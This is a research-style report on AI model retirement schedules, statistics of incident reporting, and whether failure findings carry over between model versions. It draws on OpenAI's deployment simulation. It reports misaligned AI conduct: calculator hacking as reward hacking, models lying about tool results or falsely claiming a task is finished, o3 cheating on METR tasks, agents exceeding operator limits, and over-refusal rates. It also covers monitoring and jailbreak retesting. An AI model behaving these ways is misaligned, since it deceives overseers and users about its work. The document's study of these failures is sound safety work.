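The retirement dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Those for Gemini come from *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how developers respond when providers withdraw models. These dates apply only to the providers' own services. For example, GitHub (2026) announced that its Copilot programming assistant would drop Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on 1 September, although Anthropic had not announced a retirement date for either.

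OpenAI seems to have shut off GPT-4 on schedule. Four days after the planned date, Batista (2026) reported the shutdown in *Fim de uma era*, relying on OpenAI's list, and endoflife.date also records it. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed GPT-4 among its upcoming shutdowns. But no snapshot of GPT-4 lasted the full 43 months. OpenAI retired the March 2023 snapshot in March 2026 and kept the June 2023 one until October.

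Even official shutdown dates can mislead. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer pointed out that the company had announced an October shutdown for gpt-4-1106-preview, which it had already shut off in March. OpenAI's page listed both dates for the model.

Previews and a specialised chat version lasted the shortest time of the models in the table. The others lasted at least a year, somewhat longer than the 6 to 12 months that Kim quotes from unnamed trackers of model lifecycles. The table cannot show whether models are being replaced sooner than before, because any model released in 2026 that has already been shut down must have lasted only a short time. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, still has no shutdown date.

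### How quickly researchers move on

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) offers better evidence of a trend, though it concerns the use of models rather than their availability. Trišović followed 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. Many papers mention a model only as background, so she used another language model to find the roughly 22,500 that had used one of the 62 to produce a result.

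Use of a typical model rose after its release, peaked and then fell. Trišović defined a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stayed above half its peak. With each later release year, lifespans were 23% shorter and use took 27% less time to peak. At that rate, a model released three years after another would last less than half as long (0.77³ ≈ 0.46). Use peaked after about four years for models released in 2019 and after about a year and a half for those released in 2023.

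Some of this shortening could come from the method. By the end of 2025, nobody could have observed a 2023 model peaking after four years, and Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, which removes late peaks from the recent groups. But she could estimate a peak and a lifespan for 57 of the 62 models, and the result held when she included only models that had reached a minimum age. This bias therefore probably does not explain all of the trend.

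Scientific papers also appear long after the work they describe, and researchers are a small share of users. But the sample includes open models, which anyone can keep running after their developers stop working on them. Researchers used these models less because they chose newer ones. A model can therefore stop producing much new evidence well before its provider retires it.

### What happens when a provider switches a model off

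OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for a specialised version, but warns that previews may get only two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days and gave 62 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

Providers sometimes give less notice than these policies suggest. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API on 14 January, three months later, although both look like generally available models. Google promises at least two weeks' notice for previews. But in the Google forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer noted that Google had announced on 26 February 2026 that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March, which was 11 days' notice.

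Kim studied whether developers replace a model before it becomes unavailable. He collected 22,555 commits, which are saved code changes with a short explanatory message, from GitHub, where programmers share code. He matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of those, 3,933 concerned models or services that were already unavailable.

Two people independently read a sample of 300 matched commits and judged 62% to be genuine migrations away from a retired model. The others included updates to model lists and changes that just mentioned the model's name. After correcting for this, Kim estimated that developers made 82% of genuine migrations after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval: 79% to 84%).

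For most of these late migrations, Kim's detailed results don't support the claim in his summary that the application had already started failing. The two readers classed 40% of the late migrations as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying up. So only about a third of all genuine migrations were late repairs. Some of the programs in the other late migrations may not have been in use, or their developers may have stopped calling the model earlier and cleaned up the code afterwards. The study also misses developers who changed models without naming the old one, and those who abandoned their programs.

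Longer notice seems to help, but it is hard to tell how much. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, only about 13% of migrations were late. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by 60% or a little more. But the Assistants API is the only case in that calculation with a year's notice, and leaving it meant rewriting code, so developers had an unusual reason to plan ahead. Between 59% and 97% of migrations were late for models with about six to eight months' notice, compared with 79% to 98% for those with two to four months. These ranges overlap so much that a few extra months may make little difference.

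Many late migrations came months after the shutdown. Only 9% came within a week, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. Projects that had been through an earlier retirement were no more likely to migrate in time for the next one, although they fixed the problem sooner after the shutdown. Kim found only 85 such projects, too few to rule out a modest improvement in migrating on time.

This delay can make an incident much harder to investigate. Suppose an app gives someone dangerous advice in February, the provider retires the model in April, and the person complains in May. The developer may still have a log of the conversation, but can no longer ask the model the same question or test whether a different prompt would have prevented the answer. Anthropic preserves the weights of retired models, but acknowledges that researchers lose access to the models.

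Retiring a model can also cause failures that look like the model's mistakes. In about 8% of the genuine migrations in Kim's sample, the program had hidden the loss of the model, for instance by returning an empty result or an apology. One app for identifying dog breeds no longer had a working model and answered "Golden Retriever" every time, so a user who reported that answer would have seemed to be describing a bad model.

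### How many reports to expect

The number of reports that a version attracts depends on more than its time in service. Let *r* be the chance that a conversation ends in a particular failure, *n* the number of conversations a day, *p* the share of failures that someone reports, and *T* the number of days in service. The expected number of reports, λ, is

λ = *r* × *n* × *p* × *T*.

If failures are rare and independent of one another, the actual number of reports varies around λ according to the Poisson distribution, the standard description of counts of rare events. The chance of no reports is *e*^(−λ), so the chance of at least one is

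1 − *e*^(−λ),

and the chance of at least two, the minimum for a pattern, is

1 − (1 + λ)*e*^(−λ).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model handles 20 million conversations a day and causes one serious failure in every ten million, or two a day. If people report one failure in a thousand, there will be one report every 500 days on average. Over 200 days in service, the expected number of reports, λ, is 0.4. The chance of at least one report is 33%, and the chance of two or more is 6%. About 400 failures would have occurred, and most likely nobody would have reported any of them.

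The next table uses the same invented rates and varies only the time in service. Three of the durations come from real models, but the figures are not estimates for those models.

| Days in service | A case of that length | Expected reports | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT | 0.24 | 21% | 2% |
| 200 | The example above | 0.40 | 33% | 6% |
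| 491 | GPT-5 in the API | 0.98 | 63% | 26% |
| 1,319 | GPT-4 in the API | 2.64 | 93% | 74% |
| 9,131 | A 25-year service life | 18.3 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At these rates, a failure will almost certainly produce a pattern of reports if the version stays in use, but probably no reports at all if the version is soon replaced. This case best supports the premise that versions change before reports accumulate.

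The four quantities multiply, so a rise in one can make up for a fall in another. If people reported 1 failure in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the 200-day model would get four reports on average, and the chance of two or more would be 91%. That tenfold increase in reporting would help as much as keeping the model in service for five and a half years instead of 200 days. Companies would be hard to persuade to stop improving their models, but they could add a reporting button to their apps.

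Poor labelling, by contrast, reduces the number of usable reports. If only a quarter of reports identify the version, the expected number of usable reports about the 200-day model falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Frequent updates also divide the evidence among versions. If the provider changes the model every 50 days, each version receives 0.1 reports on average, though the total over 200 days is still 0.4. Investigators could pool those reports if the versions share the fault.

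Real reports will not follow the formula exactly. When usage varies, *n* × *T* should be replaced by the total number of conversations. Reports also arrive in clusters, because a news story about one failure prompts other people to recognise and report their own. Clustering makes both long gaps between reports and sudden surges more likely than the Poisson formula predicts.

### The advantage of heavy use

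A popular AI model can build up use much faster than an aircraft type, so comparing their years in service can understate the model's exposure. The model in the example handles 20 million conversations in one day. If airlines made 10,000 flights a day with one aircraft type, they would need about five and a half years to reach 20 million flights. A conversation and a flight are very different, but the number of opportunities for something to go wrong matters more than the number of years when estimating how often it does.

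Providers can also check a random sample of conversations instead of waiting for someone to report a failure, so they don't need to know *p*. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes OpenAI doing this for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, with at least about 200,000 real conversations per model. The model in the example would handle that many in under 15 minutes. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, enough for a rough estimate of its rate.

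When a sample contains no failures, statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate how high the failure rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. For 100,000 conversations, the limit is 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000, though the true rate may be far lower.

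Outsiders can do some of this too, without access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. A language model then checked the replies for the same kinds of bad behaviour. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates were on average within about a factor of three of those OpenAI found in real use. The method also detected GPT-5.1's habit of calling a search tool as though it were a calculator.

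Rapid turnover need not prevent learning about common failures in ordinary conversation. A provider could measure them within days of release, and outsiders could make a rough estimate while the model was still in service. Evidence about these failures can accumulate before the version changes, even if incident reports do not.

Rare failures are harder to find. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, a provider would need to check about 30 million of them. The model in the example handles that many in a day and a half, but a person or program has to read them all. If an automated checker wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would produce about 3,000 false alarms alongside roughly three real failures. A large company could review 3,000 conversations by hand, and a better checker would produce fewer false alarms,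 so the search is expensive but possible.

Some failures are not visible in the conversation. Advice about medication may look reasonable until someone reports that the patient had a condition that made it dangerous. Heavy use of a model also doesn't guarantee heavy use in the setting where it fails. If a hospital tool built on a popular model handled 1,000 cases a day and made a dangerous mistake in one case out of 100,000, it would make about two such mistakes in 200 days. Billions of ordinary conversations elsewhere might reveal nothing about them.

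Outsiders also have little evidence about tasks in which a model uses tools and works through many steps. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains few examples of this kind of work. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to such tasks, predictions from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. OpenAI can sample its own records of these tasks, but outsiders depend on reports or on what the company publishes.

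Outsiders also cannot apply the rule of three to an absence of reports as if it were an absence of failures. Suppose that the model in the example serves 4 billion conversations in 200 days and nobody reports the failure. Under the rule, the rate of *reported* failures is at most about one in 1.3 billion conversations. If people report one failure in a thousand, the upper limit on the actual rate is about one in 1.3 million, several times higher than the true rate of one in ten million. If they report only one in 100,000, the limit is about one in 13,000. Without knowing how often people report failures, nobody can tell which limit applies.

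### Lessons that arrive after the model has gone

Even when reports arrive in time, someone has to work out what they mean. Anthropic's investigation of its three serving faults is one of the few AI cases with a detailed public timeline. The first fault began on 5 August 2025, and the company published its findings about six weeks later, in mid-September. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the affected models, stayed in service for another nine months. Claude Haiku 3.5 stayed for another five months, and Claude Opus 3, which may have been affected, for almost four.

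In this case, the lesson came early enough to help people who were still using the same models. But Anthropic was investigating its own systems and had access to the servers and code. The faults also affected many people at once and did not depend on a rare combination of circumstances. An outside investigator looking into one serious injury would have few of these advantages.

Some investigations would outlast almost any current model. Investigators needed eight years to explain the Boeing 737's rudder failures, more than twice as long as OpenAI served GPT-4.

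Much shorter delays can also leave a question unanswered. Kirgis and colleagues found a change in gpt-5-chat-latest that OpenAI's October 2025 update may explain. To check, researchers would need to run the same conversations on the snapshots from before and after the update. OpenAI shut off gpt-5-chat-latest on 23 July 2026, so outsiders can no longer test even the later version under that name. Researchers can still repeat the experiment behind Liu's disputed result with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 directly through OpenAI until 14 January 2027.

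## Whether a lesson from one version holds for the next

An explanation of a model's failures that comes after the provider has retired the model can still be useful if it is also true of the models people use next. *Carry-over* is the extent to which a finding about one version is true of a later one. People who argue that AI changes too fast to learn from assume that carry-over is poor.

### What carry-over requires

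A known failure will appear in the next version if its cause is still present, people use the new version in similar conditions, and no new safeguard blocks it. Suppose a model in a health app misreads the dosage tables in uploaded medicine leaflets and tells patients to take ten times the correct dose. Better training on tables could remove the cause. If the app stopped accepting leaflets, the cause would remain but patients would no longer trigger it. If the provider added a classifier that blocked dosage advice, the model might still misread the tables, and another company that served it without the classifier would still see the failure.

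The cause is usually the hardest of these to establish, and more reports of the same kind may not help. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the claim that emeralds are green, but also the claim that emeralds are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. In the same way, fifty reports of misread tables could fit a fault in one snapshot, a fault in the whole model family or a weakness that all language models share, and these explanations lead to different predictions about the next version. To choose between them, investigators have to vary the conditions, for instance by giving the same leaflet to an older model.

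Such tests are needed even when people know how a system works. Reynolds cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of invented content because the tools looked up real documents. A later evaluation found invented content in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

### Four kinds of lesson

The narrowest lesson from an incident is a fix for one output. Such a lesson depends most on the model version, because a single answer can change with the weights, the wording of the question or a setting. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports how two generations of the open model Qwen responded when asked to name the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which matched the test's answer key. Qwen3 chose the howler monkey, although it scored higher on average. A developer who had checked that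 answer in the old version could not have assumed that the new one would give it too.

Failure rates carry over better from one version to the next, but only roughly. OpenAI's graders found hateful content in 38.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). GPT-5.2's rate was less than half of GPT-5.4's, so it would have been a poor estimate for the later model, though the failure was rare in all three versions.

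When an incident's cause lies in training or product design, the lesson should hold for later versions as long as the developer keeps working in the same way. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models from the same family refused requests at similar rates, even across generations. Meta's Llama-2-7B refused 6.62% of acceptable requests, and Llama-3.1-8B, released a year later, refused 8.61%. Both models almost never produced harmful text. The study attributes this stability to the goals of post-training.

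Other studies found less stability. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused far less often than their predecessors. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models and found that, after accounting for size and release date, model family explained almost none of the remaining differences in safety violations. The three studies used different tasks and models, so they do not directly contradict one another. But they suggest that a shared model name is weak evidence that two failures have the same cause. Investigators need to know whether the developer kept the relevant part of the training.

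Lessons that recommend a practice for developers or users depend least on the model version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of tests that includes previously observed failures, and running it whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval method or most of the underlying documents change. Rerunning the tests is useful because the answers may change. Individual tests can become outdated, but a company does not have to relearn the practice with every model.

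### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The best evidence on how well failure rates carry over comes from OpenAI, which published a method called deployment simulation in June 2026. It tests a model before release on conversations that people had with the previous one. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. They take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and remove details that identify the user.
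2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the result with the forecast.

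Models and the conditions they are used in normally change together. Replaying conversations with a different model keeps those conditions the same, so if a failure disappears, the reason cannot be that users have started asking different questions.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

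Across all three updates, forecasts and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. But a high correlation is easy to achieve when some failures are hundreds of times more common than others. A harder test is whether a developer learns more from the simulation than from the old model's record.

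### The forecast that nothing changes

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a simple forecast that each failure would be exactly as common in GPT-5.4 as it had been in GPT-5.2.

They scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the observed result. If a forecast gives a failure rate of *p*, and graders find *K* failures in *N* replies, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

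and a lower score is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The team had predicted in advance that the simulation would do better on average, and the data did not support them (*p* = 0.66).

The average depends heavily on three common failures, which account for about four-fifths of the total difference between the two methods, counting differences in both directions. For "lying about tools", in which the model misstates or invents a tool's results, the old rate was 65.0 per 100,000 replies, the simulation forecast 198.2, and the observed rate was 206.8. Anyone relying on the old record would have missed this threefold rise, which the simulation forecast well. But the simulation did badly on fabricated facts, where the old rate was 267.7, the forecast was 127.2, and the observed rate was 322.3. It also did badly on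 the third category, calculator hacking.

The simulation had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This difference is partly a result of how the categories were grouped, because assuming no change is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second. A developer also cannot know before release which group a category will fall into.

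A fairer test is to compare the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2's observed rate, as a developer could have done at the time. The two differed by at least a factor of 1.5 in eight categories. The published figures show that the rate then moved in the forecast direction in five of them and in the opposite direction in three. The team's own method did better, correctly predicting the direction in 84% of the cases with large changes across the three updates. It compares one simulation with another, so that errors common to both cancel out.

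The simple forecast's results are good evidence that failure rates carry over from one version to the next. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, nine of 20 rates stayed within a factor of 1.5, the median change was about that size, and every change was less than sixfold. The old model's record was therefore a reasonable first estimate for many failures. But it was a poor guide to the failures that changed most, such as lying about tools. Those may be the failures developers most need to know about, and developers can't identify them in advance from the record alone.

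### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a failure that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to earn reward in training without doing what the developers wanted. It was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any of the releases studied. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have discovered it before GPT-5.1's release, even though GPT-5's conversations contained no examples. However, they ran the audit after the release, and finding one common failure is little evidence of how well the method would find rarer ones.

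By GPT-5.2, the rate had fallen to 11.0 per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. If OpenAI had relied on this forecast, it would have expected the problem almost to disappear. Assuming that the rate would stay at 11.0 would have been more accurate, though still too low by a factor of about three.

To find the source of the error, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation itself. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect that they sampled replies through different software from what ChatGPT uses, a problem they say they have since fixed. If the simulation had reproduced ChatGPT perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

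The conversations themselves therefore carried over well from one model to the next. The tools and software around the model were harder to reproduce, and an incident investigator who tests a model without them may wrongly conclude that a failure no longer occurs. The history of calculator hacking also shows that some lessons from an incident last longer than others. The warning that these models may pass off arithmetic as a search remained true for three models, but any figure for how often they did so was soon out of date.

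### Variation within one deployment

Williams and colleagues also compared how much each failure rate varied from week to week under one model with how much it changed when the next model was deployed. The median variation under one model was larger than the median change between successive models. Above the 75th percentile, changes between models were larger, and the largest changes of all came with new models.

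If this is right, a change of model name is a poor way to separate usable from unusable evidence about ordinary failures. But this conclusion calls for caution, because OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, which caused some of the variation within each model. Chance probably contributed too. The 200,000 conversations with GPT-5 cover about 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. If the weekly comparison used samples of that size, a failure that occurs five times in 100,000 replies would appear less than once a week on average, and its measured rate would vary from week to week even if nothing had changed.

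The study covers one developer and one model family over seven months. It leaves out business customers, the API, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. An OpenAI model produced all the labels. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but if the grader misses a kind of failure, it will miss it both times. The team finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results, and later corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison. OpenAI says the method cannot measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, which excludes many of the failures for which incident reports are most needed.

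### Conversations two to three years old

Lessons should carry over relatively well between models in the same series released months apart. A harder test is to replay the public WildChat conversations, which people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

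This is impressive for such old material, particularly since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting. People evidently still ask chatbots many of the same things. An outside researcher could use an old conversation to test a new model for a known failure, even if the model that first showed it no longer exists.

The results were much worse for the six categories most relevant to agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Sheahan and Carroll found a 37-fold gap, but that probably exaggerates the typical difference. Their post also gives an average error of 3.6 for the eight misalignment categories, which include all six agentic ones. Errors of this kind are never smaller than 1, so on that measure the agentic categories averaged at most about 4.5. A few extreme misses may explain the 37-fold figure. The difference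 between the agentic categories and the rest was still statistically significant.

Evidence from incidents involving AI agents can carry over to later models if someone preserves enough of the setting. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, with another language model imitating the tools. When a model was shown a real session and an imitated one and had to pick the real one, it at first chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood that day, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. After that, the imitation was chosen 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. A report that an AI agent deleted someone's files is therefore much more useful for testing later models if it includes the files and the tool responses.

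### Giving old evidence part of its weight

When a new version appears, investigators can count each observation of the old version as a fraction of an observation of the new one. Statisticians call this a *power prior*. The fraction, *a*, ranges from 0, which discards the old data, to 1, which gives old and new data equal weight.

For counts of rare failures, the calculation is simple. Suppose the old version had *y*₀ failures in *n*₀ uses and the new one has *y*₁ failures in *n*₁ uses. The number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, and a gamma distribution with parameters *α* and *β* describes what investigators believed about the rate before seeing any data. After both sets of data, their belief is again a gamma distribution, with parameters *α* + *ay*₀ + *y*₁ and *β* + *an*₀ + *n*₁. Its mean is the estimated failure rate:

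(*α* + *ay*₀ + *y*₁) / (*β* + *an*₀ + *n*₁).

If the investigators start with almost no information, *α* and *β* are close to zero and can be ignored. In an invented example, the old version failed 40 times in 1,000,000 uses and the new one failed once in 100,000.

| Weight on old data, *a* | Calculation | Failures per million uses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 100,000 | 10 | 0.3 to 37 |
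| 0.1 | (4 + 1) / (100,000 + 100,000) | 25 | 8 to 51 |
| 1 | (40 + 1) / (1,000,000 + 100,000) | 37 | 27 to 50 |

The estimate is very uncertain if the old data get no weight, because it then depends on a single failure. Giving the old data full weight makes the estimate look precise, but almost all of that precision comes from the old version. The interval in the bottom row excludes 10 per million, so it would be wrong if that were the new version's true rate. The new data cannot establish whether the rate has changed, because if it were still 40 per million, there would be a 9% chance of seeing one failure or none in 100,000 uses.

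Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that gives the best predictions on average. For a single rate, it is

*a* = 1 / (2*n*₀*D* + 1),

where *D* measures how far the old and new versions differ per use. If the true rates are *r*₀ and *r*₁, then *D* = *r*₀ ln(*r*₀/*r*₁) − *r*₀ + *r*₁ for Poisson counts. When the rates are equal, *D* is zero and the old data deserve full weight. If the rate fell from 40 to 10 per million, *n*₀*D* is about 25.5 and the best weight is only 0.02.

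Investigators do not know both true rates, but they can make a reasonable guess from earlier updates. The median change among OpenAI's 20 categories was about a factor of 1.5, and a change of that size from 40 per million gives a weight of 0.12 for a rise and 0.15 for a fall. The guess need not be exact, because predictions get only slightly worse if the weight is twice the ideal one. Reznik's general formula assumes that the new data outweigh what investigators borrow from the old, which is not quite true here, so these weights are approximate.

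The formula also limits the value of a long record. If the true failure rate fell from 40 to 10 per million uses, the old data are worth at most about 20,000 uses of the new version, even if the old version was used a billion times. Heavy use of a model gives a very good estimate of that model's failure rate, but beyond a certain point, more use doesn't improve the estimate for its successor.

A company that sees few failures in a new version's first week could ignore the old data (*a* = 0) and announce a large improvement, while a critic could give the old data full weight (*a* = 1) and deny that anything had improved. Both should therefore choose the weight before they see the new data. Using the same weight for every kind of failure is also risky, because old data can hide a new problem. If the old version had no failures of some kind in 1,000,000 uses and the new one has 5 in 100,000,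 the estimate is 50 per million with no weight on the old data, 25 with a weight of 0.1 and 4.5 with full weight. If OpenAI had pooled data from GPT-5.1's first weeks with GPT-5's, calculator hacking would have looked much less common than it was.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) similarly proposes using an older model's results to help rank new models. In its simulations, the old results improved the ranking when there were few new trials, but in some cases they made it worse. If the failures come from voluntary reports, the calculation also assumes that people report them as often as before.

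### Whether fixes survive an update

Developers learn from incidents partly by making fixes, such as a prompt that steers the model away from a known mistake. An update causes a *regression* when it brings back a failure that had been fixed or loses a behaviour that had been correct. Anthropic had a regression in the software around the model when removing a workaround exposed a serving fault.

Recent studies of regressions in AI models mostly measure whether new versions still give the correct answers that old ones gave. This is only indirect evidence of whether fixes made after real incidents last, but a fix that relies on the old model's behaviour could be lost in the same way.

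In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept two prompts fixed while changing the model that used them to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, exact agreement with human graders fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under a prompt that asked directly for a grade, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under one that worked through a list of questions. A developer who had carefully tested the direct prompt on the old model would have lost a good part of the benefit of that work by upgrading. Under the question-based prompt, agreement fell from 47.9% with Qwen2.5 to 15.2% with Qwen3, then rose to 56.4% with Qwen3.5, so even a large drop may last for only one version.

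A new version can do better on average and still fail cases that the old one got right. When Yu and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with version 3.5, overall agreement rose, but the newer model got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the older one had got right. Sheng and Lu examined five updates within families of small open models, and each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved 43 to 125 of the problems analysed, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. Many of the losses were on programming problems that the old model had solved with confidence, so checking only its doubtful answers would have missed them.

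Some apparent regressions are due to chance. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) therefore asked each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times per version. From Llama 3 to 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of questions reliably better and 10.3% reliably worse. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, it rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% better and 12.7% worse. Llama 3.1 did worse than its predecessor in physics, and Qwen3 did worse in law, but a user choosing by the average would not have known this. Asking each Llama version every question only once would have missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found would have been noise.

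Cacioli reports that Qwen got worse on 254 questions, no more than shuffling the version labels could produce. Qwen's results changed on 560 questions in total. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each change, no more than about 299 would have been for the worse 95% of the time, which matches the threshold Cacioli gives. The check therefore seems to show only that deteriorations did not outnumber improvements, and leaves open whether the changes were real. The size of the changes is better evidence that they were real. The typical changed question moved by nine correct answers out of ten, which repeated questioning of an unchanged model would very rarely produce. All the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion weights, so the proportions may differ in the large commercial models that most incidents involve.

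An AI system's average performance can improve without its security improving. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes a study by Elgedawy and colleagues, who had nine AI platforms write code for online shops in three rounds between November 2023 and March 2025. By the last round, every platform produced working code for every task after requests for revision, but the number of security flaws had not fallen consistently. A customer who checked only whether the shop worked would have seen the improvement but missed the flaws. The study tested whole platforms, so the results could be due to the models or to the software around them.

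One way to limit such losses is to keep the old version for requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, using signals such as the new model's confidence to identify them. No signal worked best across tasks and updates. Sending requests back also gives up some answers that the new model would have got right, so only one of the three cases they describe in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The method also requires access to the old model, so it stops working for a commercial model once the provider retires the old version.

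## Which failures recur across model generations

A new model version can fail questions the old one answered correctly, and answer others the old one failed, while still making much the same kinds of mistake. These kinds matter more for incident reporting than the individual answers, because a 2023 warning about invented court cases is still useful if models invent them in 2026.

Four failures are documented well enough to trace across dated model versions: invented citations in court filings, flattery of users, cheating on tasks, and agents acting outside the limits their operators set. The evidence comes from two sources that sometimes disagree: incidents, which show that a failure reached the outside world, and repeated tests, which show whether the models changed.

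### What counts as recurrence

A failure *recurs* when the same pattern appears in a different version under comparable conditions. Those conditions include the task, tools, permissions and instructions, and they can matter more than the version. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks and under 1% at another set (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). Anyone who tested o3 on the first set and its successor on the second could have concluded that OpenAI had almost eliminated cheating.

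A failure is *persistent* if it appears in every version tested, *returning* if it almost disappears and then comes back, and *fading* if it becomes rarer and stays rare. It is *new* if earlier versions had the opportunity to show it but did not, as with the calculator hacking that appeared in GPT-5.1. These labels depend on which versions people compare, so a failure that seems to fade between two generations may turn out to be returning when someone tests a third.

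Incident reports can make a failure look worse even as the models improve. If the failure rate halves but people use the model three times as much, the number of failures rises by half. Companies also give newer models wider permissions. A chatbot that misunderstood an instruction in 2023 could usually only write a bad answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake in 2026 might delete a customer's files.

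Press attention also skews the record, because the main registers rely on it. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and warned that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. The number of reports per incident ranged from 1 to 58, so counting reports instead of incidents would give disproportionate weight to a few famous cases.

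Better detection can have the same effect. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses its reasoning models to search ChatGPT conversations for misbehaviour. On an expert-labelled test set, GPT-5 was better than o3 at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than o1. A company that upgrades its checker along with its model may therefore record more failures just because it misses fewer.

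A failure can also recur without being noticed. Developers usually add known failures to their tests and may train the next model until it passes, but that model may still fail in slightly different situations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing and also ran new automated attacks. Rerunning old jailbreaks can reveal failures that have returned, and new attacks help show whether the fixes work beyond the examples that prompted them.

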